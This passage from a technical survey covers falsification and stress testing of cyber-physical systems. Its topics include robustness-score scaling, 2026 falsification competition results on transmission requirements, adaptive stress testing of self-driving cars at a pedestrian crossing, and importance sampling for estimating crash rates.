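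Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. It makes the outcome of a search depend on the choice of units. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour, for example, would turn the 1,500 into 90,000. In one of their tests, rescaling a signal reduced Breach's successes from 30 to zero. They also note that most industrial requirements have this "if … then" form, with a trigger and a required response, so the problem can affect ordinary requirements.

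An engineer could divide each margin by the typical size of its signal, but would have to guess that size. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes replacing the smallest value with an average, so that every reading affects the score. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed formula for combining the margins would avoid the problem.

Their own method doesn't combine the margins at all. It works on one half of the requirement at a time, and chooses between the halves as a gambler might choose between two slot machines. The payoff for each half is

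(highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far.

A fall from 1,500 to 750 and a fall from 20 to 10 both count as 0.5, regardless of units. An "if … then" requirement is violated only when the "if" half is true and the "then" half is false at the same time, so the method measures one half only at moments when the other already meets its condition. ForeSee, a later tool built on Breach, applies a similar idea to requirements with many parts. It calculates a margin for one part, treats the others as true or false, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which part to work on.

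### Requirements with no slope

Requirement AT51 is that after shifting into first gear, the car must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Gears are whole numbers, so a car can't be nearly in first. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the robustness score for such requirements stays at fixed values such as 0.5. A run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one that holds it for 20, although the first is much closer to a failure. Simulated annealing keeps any change that doesn't raise the score, so when the score is flat, it moves at random. A judge that gives only yes-or-no answers about a language model's output would create the same problem for a search.

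Another difficulty, according to Hoxha and colleagues, is that the gear responds to the car's speed with a delay, so the search has to find the right pedal movements some time before the shift they cause.

Engineers can replace robustness with their own score. The tool ATheNA takes a weighted average of the two, and for AT51 its developers set the weight of robustness to zero. Their hand-written score rewards throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three points, together with hard braking. This score comes close to specifying an input that violates the requirement. The developers found that input by reverse-engineering the model, which someone testing an unfamiliar system couldn't do.

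Two other tools need less inside knowledge. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, rewarding each step of a run by how much it helps break the requirement. Part-X, an optimiser in the Python version of S-TaLiRo, splits the possible inputs into regions and concentrates on the promising ones. It can handle jumps in the robustness if the robustness is locally smooth. Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs fail, but these estimates should be treated with caution. For AT52, another gear requirement, it found failures in all ten trials but still gave a 95% confidence interval of zero to zero.

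### The 2026 results

Corso and colleagues trace the competition back to 2017. Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification category, which covers about 30 requirements. The models include the car's transmission, a pacemaker, a steam condenser and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Each tool got ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers independently checked most of the reported failures.

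The table shows results for four of the transmission requirements, with inputs that stay constant for five seconds at a time and can then jump. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the median number of simulations in those successful trials.

| | AT1 (car speed) | AT2 (engine speed) | AT51 (first gear) | AT6b (both speeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 10 (13) | 10 (16) | 10 (588) |
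| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (17) | 10 (11) | 4 (954) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (86) | 10 (31) | 9 (180) |
| CRLFal | 10 (24) | 10 (11) | 10 (36) | 10 (64) |
| FlexiFal | no result | 10 (60) | 10 (75) | 10 (250) |
| ForeSee | 8 (381) | 7 (25) | 10 (23) | 10 (245) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (36) | 9 (160) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,226) | 10 (10) | 10 (8) | 6 (538) |

Uniform random search picks every value at random and ignores the robustness. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal build a fast approximation of the system and search that first. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and here it uses an optimiser other than Part-X. The eighth tool, FalCAuN, doesn't support this kind of input.

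Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, which seems right. Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements, so its figures look worse than they should. The medians leave out failed trials, which makes tools that often fail look better than they are. FReaK did not take part in 2026, though it was the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues took from the 2025 competition.

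### When search pays

Random search found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial. It needed only about 15 simulations for AT2 and AT51, so no other search could save many, and most of the tools needed more. On AT51, only two of the seven tools needed fewer.

On AT1, by contrast, random search made 15,000 attempts without finding a failure, which puts the share of failing inputs below 0.02% with 95% confidence. The first 20 seconds contain four throttle values and four brake values. Even if each only had to fall in the best third of its range, a random input would get all eight right about once in 6,561 tries, and the real set of failing inputs is smaller because full throttle exceeds the limit by just 0.2 mph. Guiding the search helps a great deal here, but not reliably. ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, never broke AT1, even though its hand-written score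 rewarded high throttle and light braking.

Yet anyone who has driven a car could break AT1 by holding the accelerator down, and GLLMPro broke it on the first simulation in every trial. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much this success depends on knowing what the inputs are. When they gave a small language model only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one trial of ten. When they added the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. This knowledge didn't help with AT51, a requirement about gears, where their main version found no failure in ten trials of 100 simulations each.

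Cruder methods can exploit the same fact. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) reports that simple, coarse inputs solve typical falsification problems immediately or after small changes, so it makes sense to try extreme inputs before running any optimiser.

Of the four requirements, AT6b provides the strongest evidence for guided search. Random search needed a median of 588 simulations to find a failure, while CRLFal needed 64 and ForeSee, which is designed to avoid the scale problem, needed 245. ARIsTEO succeeded in only four trials, so bad guidance can be worse than none. The scale problem may explain this result, though ARIsTEO's approximation of the car could also be the cause.

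Whether such savings matter depends on how long each simulation takes. Going from 588 runs to 64 saves about nine minutes if each run takes a second, but three weeks if each takes an hour. The search itself also takes time. The strongest language model Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used took 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission model.

How rare a failure is also depends on which inputs the tester allows. In the other version of the competition, where each team chooses the shape of its inputs, random search found a violation of AT51 in one trial out of ten, after 923 simulations. With the five-second steps, it found one in every trial. For the same car and requirement, changing the inputs made more difference than most of the optimisers did.

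Research papers may give too favourable a picture of guided search because of how they select their problems. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) leaves out requirements that random search breaks within 75 runs more than half the time. It also leaves out the pacemaker, because its robustness takes only a few values. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing optimisers, but they remove the cases where guidance is unnecessary and a case where robustness gives the search little guidance. An engineer with a new system doesn't know in advance which kind of case it is, but can find out with little computation by running a batch of random tests.

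Guided searches can also miss failures. In 2026, none of the tools tested on the steam condenser's requirement found a failure, although FReaK had found one in each of its ten trials the year before, after 45 simulations on average.

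## Adaptive stress testing of a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended AST from aircraft to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They chose a very simple situation in which one car approaches a crossing on an otherwise empty street while one or two pedestrians try to cross.

### The car and the pedestrians

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its target speed (here 25 mph) and the gap to whatever is ahead. When a pedestrian is in the road, the model treats the nearest one as a car to follow. Since the pedestrian isn't moving along the road, the car stops. The model ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would find the flaw.

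At each time step, the search chooses six numbers for each pedestrian, consisting of two accelerations, along and across the road, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A collision can therefore result from unusual movement by the pedestrian, a bad sensor reading or both. The disturbance model uses a bell curve centred on zero for each number, so the pedestrian is most likely to walk straight on and the sensor is most likely to make no error. Koren and colleagues set the widths of these curves themselves, and acknowledge that real pedestrians would also react to the car.

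A collision scores zero. A run without one loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. Each step before the end also subtracts log(1 + M) from the score, where M measures how far that step's disturbances are from average, in standard deviations.

This last term stands in for the log-likelihood but ranks runs differently. Suppose one run has a single violent disturbance with M = 10, and another has ten mild ones with M = 1. The first loses 2.4 points and the second loses 6.9, so the first scores higher. Under a bell curve, each disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2, which totals 50 for the first run and 5 for the second. The first run is therefore about 10¹⁹ times less likely, even though it scores higher. The best-scoring failure in this experiment may not be the most likely one.

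### Tree search against deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues compared the seed-based tree search from the aircraft work with *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network takes the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car and outputs an average and a spread for each disturbance. The simulator samples disturbances from these distributions, and training shifts the network towards those that scored well. Unlike the tree search, this method can adjust a disturbance slightly, for example by making a turn a little tighter.

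| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Best score, tree search | The same without sensor noise | Best score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

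Deep learning found the better-scoring failure every time. Part of the gap comes from sensor noise. Random seeds always add a little noise, and the penalties for it add up over a long run, while the network can learn to set the noise almost to zero. This improves the score without making the failure more realistic, since real sensors always have some error. But deep learning still scored better when the noise was left out.

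The step counts are less convincing. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. That is true in the first and third cases, but in the second it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average step count for tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three cases. Compared with a single search, deep learning took one-sixth as many steps in the first case, 43 times as many in the second and one-sixteenth as many in the third. The tree-search count also stops at the first collision, before the algorithm has reached its final answer. Deep learning seems worth using when a collision is hard to produce, unlike in the second case, where the pedestrian only has to keep walking.

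### Collisions that no driver could avoid

The second case is also the only one with a clear lesson for engineers. The program ignores the pedestrian until they are in the road, when it is too late to stop, so the fix is to make it account for pedestrians who are still on the pavement. In the other two cases a pedestrian turns towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran into the same problem and a second one. They put two cars and two pedestrians at the crossing and used a tree search to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. An engineer would have learned nothing from a failure of this kind, and the search found no other kind.

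To deal with blame, they used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules designed so that no collisions would happen if everybody followed them. RSS gives a safe distance for each situation. For a car heading towards somebody who isn't moving along the road, it is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b how hard it must then brake. If a pedestrian is in the car's path and the distance falls below d, the car has to brake at b or harder once the response time is over. If the pedestrian comes in from the side when the car is already closer than d, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards them. It isn't at fault even if it doesn't brake.

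With the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a set share of the run. Corso and colleagues trained one network with the old reward and one with the new, then drew 1,000 runs from each. Most collisions found with the old reward were not the car's fault. Every collision found with the new reward involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Since only such collisions counted, the result mainly shows that they exist and that the search can find them.

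The rule depends on a judgement about how quickly a car should react. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car had no delay, and braking to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 25 mph, these settings give a safe distance of about 9 metres, but a response time of one second would increase it to about 22 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and the car brakes too slowly and hits them, the car is at fault when the response time is set to zero, but the pedestrian is at fault when it is set to one second. Corso and colleagues warn industrial users to choose these numbers carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

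RSS also requires less than a careful driver would do. Under RSS, the car might not even be at fault for the one flaw that Koren and colleagues thought worth repairing, if the pedestrian reached the kerb when the car was less than 9 metres away. A search with this reward would then miss that collision.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test on a simulated highway. A collision counts only if the other car left a safe distance when it changed lanes or braked, assuming a response time of 0.2 seconds. The method first trains a network to cause such collisions, then replays its manoeuvres from other starting positions and speeds. With the same budget, the two steps together find 60–70% more valid failures than the network alone. This result suggests that searches with a fixed starting position, like those in the ACAS X and crossing experiments, miss many failures.

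### Rewarding unlike failures

To get rid of near-copies, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from the best ones found so far. They cut each path into the same number of pieces, find the centre of each piece, and average the distances between matching centres. With the same number of iterations as before, the 25 failures now broke down as follows:

| What happened | Old reward | With the bonus |
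|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car braked too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car followed the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 now pointed to possible faults in the driving program. But the bonus measures where people and cars went, not why they collided, so two pedestrians who walk into a stopped car from different directions count as two different failures. The search may also accept somewhat less likely failures to get the bonus.

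Corso and colleagues tested the blame rule and the bonus separately. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) put a diversity bonus into the same reward as penalties for harsh or unnatural driving. They searched simulated Hong Kong traffic that used models of ordinary drivers instead of self-driving software. Their results suggest that penalizing implausible driving doesn't have to reduce the number of failures found. With the penalties, 85% of searches found a collision, compared with 76% without them, and the average number of distinct collisions per search rose from 381 to 428.

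Testers can also remove duplicate failures afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each failure as a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, and group similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures per driving program to about 12 patterns for a person to review.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

All these experiments used simple simulators. An expensive simulator models the sensors and the car's physics in detail and can run a company's complete driving software, but it may be too slow for the hundreds of thousands of steps that deep learning needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do most of the searching in a cheap simulator and carry the result over with the *backward algorithm*:

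1. Run AST in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the disturbances in the expensive simulator, and start training a network from a point ten steps before the end.
3. When training finds a failure from there, move the starting point back four steps and continue.
4. If training finds nothing within a set number of rounds, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, discard the failure as a product of the cheap simulator.

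When training starts near the end of the original failure, the network has to choose only a few disturbances correctly. When it later starts from earlier points, it has already learned the final steps. Because training includes some randomness, the network can also depart from the original failure if causing one in the high-fidelity simulator requires slightly different disturbances.

Koren and colleagues tested this on four pairs of simulators, again using the pedestrian crossing. Each percentage is relative to the figure for a direct search in the simulator that takes more compute.

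| What the cheap simulator simplified | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | The same, reusing the network from the cheap search | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) | 57,200 |
| No smoothing of sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) | 112,000 |
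| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | not possible | 100,000 |

Reusing the network gave the largest savings when it worked, but in other trials the reused network found no failure while a fresh one did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the reused network first and switching to a fresh one if it finds no failure.

How much time this saves overall depends on how much faster the fast simulator is. In the third row, 112,000 steps in the fast simulator saved at most 42,050 steps in the slow one, which is worthwhile only if a fast step takes less than 38% as long as a slow one. Existing simulators don't always differ by that much. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used two pairs of them, and the fast simulator was four times faster in a highway scenario but only 1.8 times faster at a pedestrian crossing.

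The difference in running time was much larger in a trial on DriveSim, NVIDIA's simulator for the car industry. The backward algorithm took 4,060 steps and ten hours to find a failure there. At that speed, the 45,000 or so steps of a typical direct search would take more than four days. Koren and colleagues didn't run a direct search for comparison, and the simple formula still controlled the car.

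They say they hope most failures in the high-fidelity simulator also exist in the low-fidelity one. Sorokin and colleagues tested this by running 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two driving programs that also run on research vehicles. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one program and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on runs without a failure. Only 1.7% of scenarios produced a failure in both simulators, and at most about a quarter of the failures in one also occurred in the other. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the low-fidelity simulator found no failure that was reproduced in the high-fidelity one.

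The backward algorithm can handle some of this, because it only needs a failure that is close to a real one. But its best results came from pairs in which one simulator was a simplified copy of the other, and it might save much less compute when the simulators are unrelated.

Sorokin and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict when the two simulators will agree, and use the faster one only when it predicts they will. Their search is a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best scenarios so far. In the same time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search using only the slower simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. They credit the classifier, but using it found only 17–22% more failures than choosing between the simulators at random, so most of the gain seems to come from having a faster simulator. The method also misses some failures,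 since 16–20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator failed when rerun in the slower one.

AST has a modest record on complete driving software. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) compares testing methods on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. AST found five safety violations, random testing found one, and the paper's own search method found 13.

### Asking people before the search

AST needs a probability for every disturbance, and sometimes that probability is unknown. This is common when the disturbances are choices, such as whether a nearby car changes lanes, and the choices depend on one another.

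One response is to drop likelihood from the reward. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, which tests language models that drive a simulated car. Their tree search removes sensor readings, adds noise or rewords the prompt, and is rewarded when the model's choice of action becomes less consistent. The reward does not depend on how often such a change would happen, although they note that it could penalise unlikely sensor failures. The search also could not avoid much testing, because there were only 240 possible prompts for each traffic situation. They estimate that trying all of them in 20 situations would take 24,000 model responses and could cost more than $100.

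Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replace likelihood with human judgement. People look at moments from earlier simulations and label each one dangerous or safe. They don't have to invent scenarios or choose where the search starts. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and the search earns

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

at each step. Here μ is the network's average estimate that the moment is dangerous, σ² is how much its estimates vary when it repeats the prediction, h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and β puts the two on a similar scale. The idea is to rely on the distance when the network is unsure. But numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the network's opinion always keeps at least three quarters of the weight.

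Du and Driggs-Campbell tested this on a driving program in simulated highway traffic, where the search controlled the eight nearest cars. They measured the share of each failing run in which the car's driving was unsafe under RSS. For one starting position, the median share rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32% with the labels. Using the driving program's own estimates of which moments mattered most made little difference, so the human observers seem to have supplied information that the program couldn't.

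The failures found this way contain more bad driving, which should make them more useful to engineers, but Du and Driggs-Campbell don't claim to find more failures or more likely ones. They report that performance levelled off after a manageable number of labels, but not how many hours the labelling took, or what the same people could have achieved by reviewing failures after an ordinary search. Later searches can reuse the labels, whereas people would have to review each new batch of failures from scratch. But people can only label dangers they recognise, so the labels won't help the search find a crash that develops through a series of moments that all look safe.

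## Estimating a self-driving car's crash rate with importance sampling

The searches at the pedestrian crossing found collisions, but they don't measure how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, which we need to know to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Naive Monte Carlo is too slow when crashes are rare. Importance sampling can need far fewer runs because it makes crashes common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated rate to account for this.

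### Weighting the crashes

Let P(x) be the probability of the disturbances x under the disturbance model, which here is a model of normal traffic. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x) over every x that leads to a crash. The tester chooses a second distribution, the *proposal distribution* q(x), and multiplies and divides each term by it:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)], where both sums cover only the crashes.

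The right-hand side is an average over runs from q, in which a crash counts as its *weight*, P(x)/q(x), and any other run counts as zero. So the tester can draw N runs from q, add up the weights of the ones that crashed, and divide by N. A crash that is 1,000 times as likely under q as in normal traffic has a weight of 0.001.

Suppose a car crashes exactly when another driver cuts in front of it and then brakes hard, and that the two events are independent and each happens in one run in 1,000. The crash probability is then one in a million. The tester samples runs from a proposal distribution in which each event happens half the time. A quarter of these runs end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. About 100 of every 400 runs will crash, which gives an estimate of 100 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 400 = 10⁻⁶. About 300 runs are enough for a typical error of 10%.

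The ideal proposal is the normal distribution restricted to crashes:

q*(x) = P(x)/p if x leads to a crash, and 0 otherwise.

Every run from q* crashes, and every crash has the weight P(x) / (P(x)/p) = p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can use q* directly, because writing it down requires knowing p and which disturbances cause crashes. A good proposal approximates q* by making crashes common while keeping their relative frequencies the same as in normal traffic. A proposal concentrated on the single most likely crash, the one AST looks for, would leave out all the others.

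When a proposal gets the relative frequencies wrong, the weights become unequal, and a few crashes with large weights dominate the estimate. Let c be the standard deviation of the crashes' weights divided by their average. If crashes are still fairly rare under the proposal, a typical relative error of e takes about

(1 + c²) / e² crashes.

If the weights are equal, c is zero and the formula gives 100 crashes for a 10% error, the same number that naive Monte Carlo needs. If c is 3, the tester needs 1,000 crashes for the same error.

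Unequal weights are a serious problem in traffic simulations because a run's weight is the product of a ratio for every disturbance that the proposal alters. If 500 disturbances each follow a bell curve and don't affect whether the car crashes, shifting each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the number of runs needed by e⁵, or about 150. Shifting each by a fifth of a standard deviation multiplies it by e²⁰, or about 500 million.

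### Approaching the ideal through easier thresholds

O'Kelly and colleagues look for a good proposal with the *cross-entropy method*. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as bell curves with movable centres, and looks for the member q closest to q*, meaning the one with the lowest cross-entropy, −Σ q*(x) log q(x). In practice, the tester chooses the settings that make crashes as likely as possible, weighting each crash by its normal probability.

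The difficulty is that this needs a sample of crashes, and at the start there are none. The method therefore begins with events that are only somewhat dangerous:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at first is the normal distribution.
2. Rank the runs by a measure of danger and set a temporary threshold that only the worst few per cent reach. If that would be stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
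3. Weight those runs by P(x)/q(x), and fit the next proposal to them.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Then draw a fresh batch from the best proposal and use it to estimate p.

For an invented example, suppose the only disturbance is how hard the driver ahead brakes. It follows a bell curve, and our car crashes if the braking is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million runs. The temporary threshold is the hardest 10% of braking, and the method can move only the centre of the curve. With large batches, it goes as follows:

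| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (the real one) | 4.95 |

After four rounds, 58% of runs end in a crash, and about 540 new runs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%. Without the weights in the third step, the centre would keep moving towards harder braking, even though most crashes in normal traffic would be only just past the threshold.

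### Six cars on a Californian highway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The car under test shared the road with five others. To model normal traffic, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of the real highway. They treated the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer as random, so that each run had slightly different drivers. Adding the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds gave the search about 500 dimensions.

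They tested two driving programs, one that relied mainly on a laser scanner and one that also used camera images. A run counted as dangerous if the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they were, fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. This isn't quite the same as counting crashes, because the simulator measured the time from the centre of the car and stopped when the car's body hit something. Sideswipes therefore gave lower values than front or rear collisions, and many of the dangerous events at the strictest thresholds were sideswipes.

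The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo, with the largest gains for the rarest events. It learned to box in the car under test and to make the cars behind it 20% faster. The gain is much smaller than in the braking example, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposal close to normal traffic. For example, the method could shift the average of each of the 404 network numbers by at most 0.01. This kept the other drivers reasonably realistic and prevented extreme weights.

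Here are some of their estimates, in dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors:

| Program and threshold | Naive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner, 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Laser scanner, 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Camera, 0.22 seconds | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera, 0.24 seconds | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| Camera, 0.25 seconds | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

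For the laser-scanner program, the naive figures come from 1.3 million runs and the others from 100,000. For the camera program, both sets come from 50,000 runs.

These numbers exclude the runs used to learn the proposal, which for the laser-scanner program came to 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000). For a single estimate, the tester would have done better to use all 600,000 runs on naive Monte Carlo, which would have given a standard error of about 4.5 at 0.14 seconds, half that of the cross-entropy method.

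Importance sampling did better on the camera program, whose simulations took about 15 times as long. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the faster program and learned the proposal in only 20,000 runs. At 0.22 seconds, naive Monte Carlo would have needed roughly two to five times as many runs for the same precision, even counting the runs used to learn the proposal. At 0.25 seconds, where dangerous events are more common, the cross-entropy estimate had a larger standard error than the naive one.

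The cross-entropy estimates also tend to be low. In seven of the eight comparisons O'Kelly and colleagues reported, the cross-entropy estimate was below the naive one, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, since estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, but unequal weights would also produce this pattern. If a few rare runs carry much of the total weight, most samples will contain too few of them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

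### Changing only the critical moments

Highway traffic has a large number of dimensions because many vehicles may be making choices every second, but a crash usually depends on only a few of those choices. About 91.5% of deaths in American road crashes in 2018 were in crashes involving one or two vehicles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore let nearly all the simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time, and altered one driver's behaviour at moments when it could matter.

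Altering only a few choices keeps the weights manageable, because every unaltered choice contributes a factor of exactly 1. Suppose a driver would normally cut in at a certain moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the proposal raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A run with two such moments has only two factors other than 1, however many other cars are on the road.

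The tester also needs a way to recognise these moments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe how the current version does it. For each nearby driver, it calculates

the sum, over all possible manoeuvres, of (normal probability of the manoeuvre) × (chance that it leads to a crash).

If this number is above zero for any driver, the moment is critical, and the proposal alters the driver with the highest value. That driver becomes more likely to choose the manoeuvres that contribute most to the sum. This follows from the ideal proposal, which favours disturbances that are both likely in normal traffic and likely to end in a crash. The tester doesn't know the chance of a crash because the driving program is a black box, so the tester estimates it using a model of a human driver in place of the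 program.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to alter the traffic in a way that minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because it spreads the credit for a crash over every step of the run. Their method deletes the uncritical steps and joins the rest, so the network learns only from steps where its choices could have affected the outcome. They report deleting 99.3% of the steps in a demonstration that generated unusual crashes.

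A theorem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why deleting uncritical data helps. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, how to adjust its settings. If the adjustments from uncritical data are random and cancel out on average, deleting that data removes much of the noise from the estimate without changing its average. If a fraction f of the data is critical, and critical and uncritical data produce adjustments of equal size, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of at least 1/f. With 0.7% of the data left, 1/f is about 140.

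Liu and Feng acknowledge that real data meet these conditions only approximately, and that the critical moments are hard to identify. If the tester deletes a moment that mattered, the network can't learn from it.

### More crashes, but less from each one

The *Nature* article compares the altered traffic with normal traffic in a highway simulation. The first two rows below are its figures, and the third comes from multiplying them:

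| | Normal traffic | Altered traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ | 20,300 times as many |
| Tests needed | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ | 2,100 times fewer |
| Crashes among those tests | 30 | 292 | 9.7 times as many |

Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, but testing became only about 2,100 times faster because the crashes had unequal weights. In normal traffic every crash counts equally, and 30 crashes are enough for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate, since (1.645/0.3)² is about 30. In the altered traffic, the same precision took about 290 crashes. By the earlier formula, 1 + c² must be about 9.7, so the standard deviation of the weights was nearly three times their average. The weights would vary roughly this much if a tenth of the crashes carried almost all the weight.

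A tester who only counted crashes would therefore overstate the benefit of this method almost tenfold. The first study's finding of 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events calls for the same caution. For the laser-scanner program, O'Kelly and colleagues found 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events, but the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

A speed-up of 2,100 is still very large. In a second comparison, Feng and colleagues report one of about 100,000.

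The researchers also tried the method with a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they used an urban test track in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and a highway track in Ypsilanti. The car drove on an otherwise empty track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic and fed it to the car's software. This let the virtual drivers attempt dangerous manoeuvres without putting anyone at risk.

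These trials used a real car instead of a simulated one, so they included real brakes, tyres and delays. But the traffic model still generated the other drivers, so the trials couldn't show whether people on public roads behave as the model assumes.

### What "unbiased" leaves out

Papers on this method often describe its estimates as unbiased, meaning that over many repeated tests they would average out to the failure probability *under the traffic model*. If the model is wrong, that average will differ from the failure probability on real roads.

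In the example with the cut-in and the hard braking, suppose that real drivers do each of these in one run in 500, not one in 1,000. The true crash rate is then four in a million, but the estimate will still be close to one in a million, and more runs will only bring it closer to that. Once somebody discovers the mistake, the tester can correct it without new runs by recalculating the weights of the old ones, which become (0.002/0.5)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, four times what they were.

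Mistakes in the traffic model are hard to discover because data are scarcest for the behaviour that causes crashes. The 2021 model drew on 14,000 lane changes by drivers in Michigan. If one lane change in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind, a data set of that size will most likely contain none, and a model that estimates probabilities by counting would give that kind a probability of zero. Feng and colleagues found that the speeds and the gaps between vehicles in their model matched real traffic well, but that is a test of ordinary driving. O'Kelly and colleagues also point out that recordings of human drivers show how they react to one another, not how they would react to a self-driving car.

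Even with a perfect traffic model, an estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose a car has two kinds of crash, A and B, and each happens once in a million runs of normal traffic. The proposal makes A common but leaves B as rare as before, because nobody expected B. Now 100 teams each carry out 10,000 runs:

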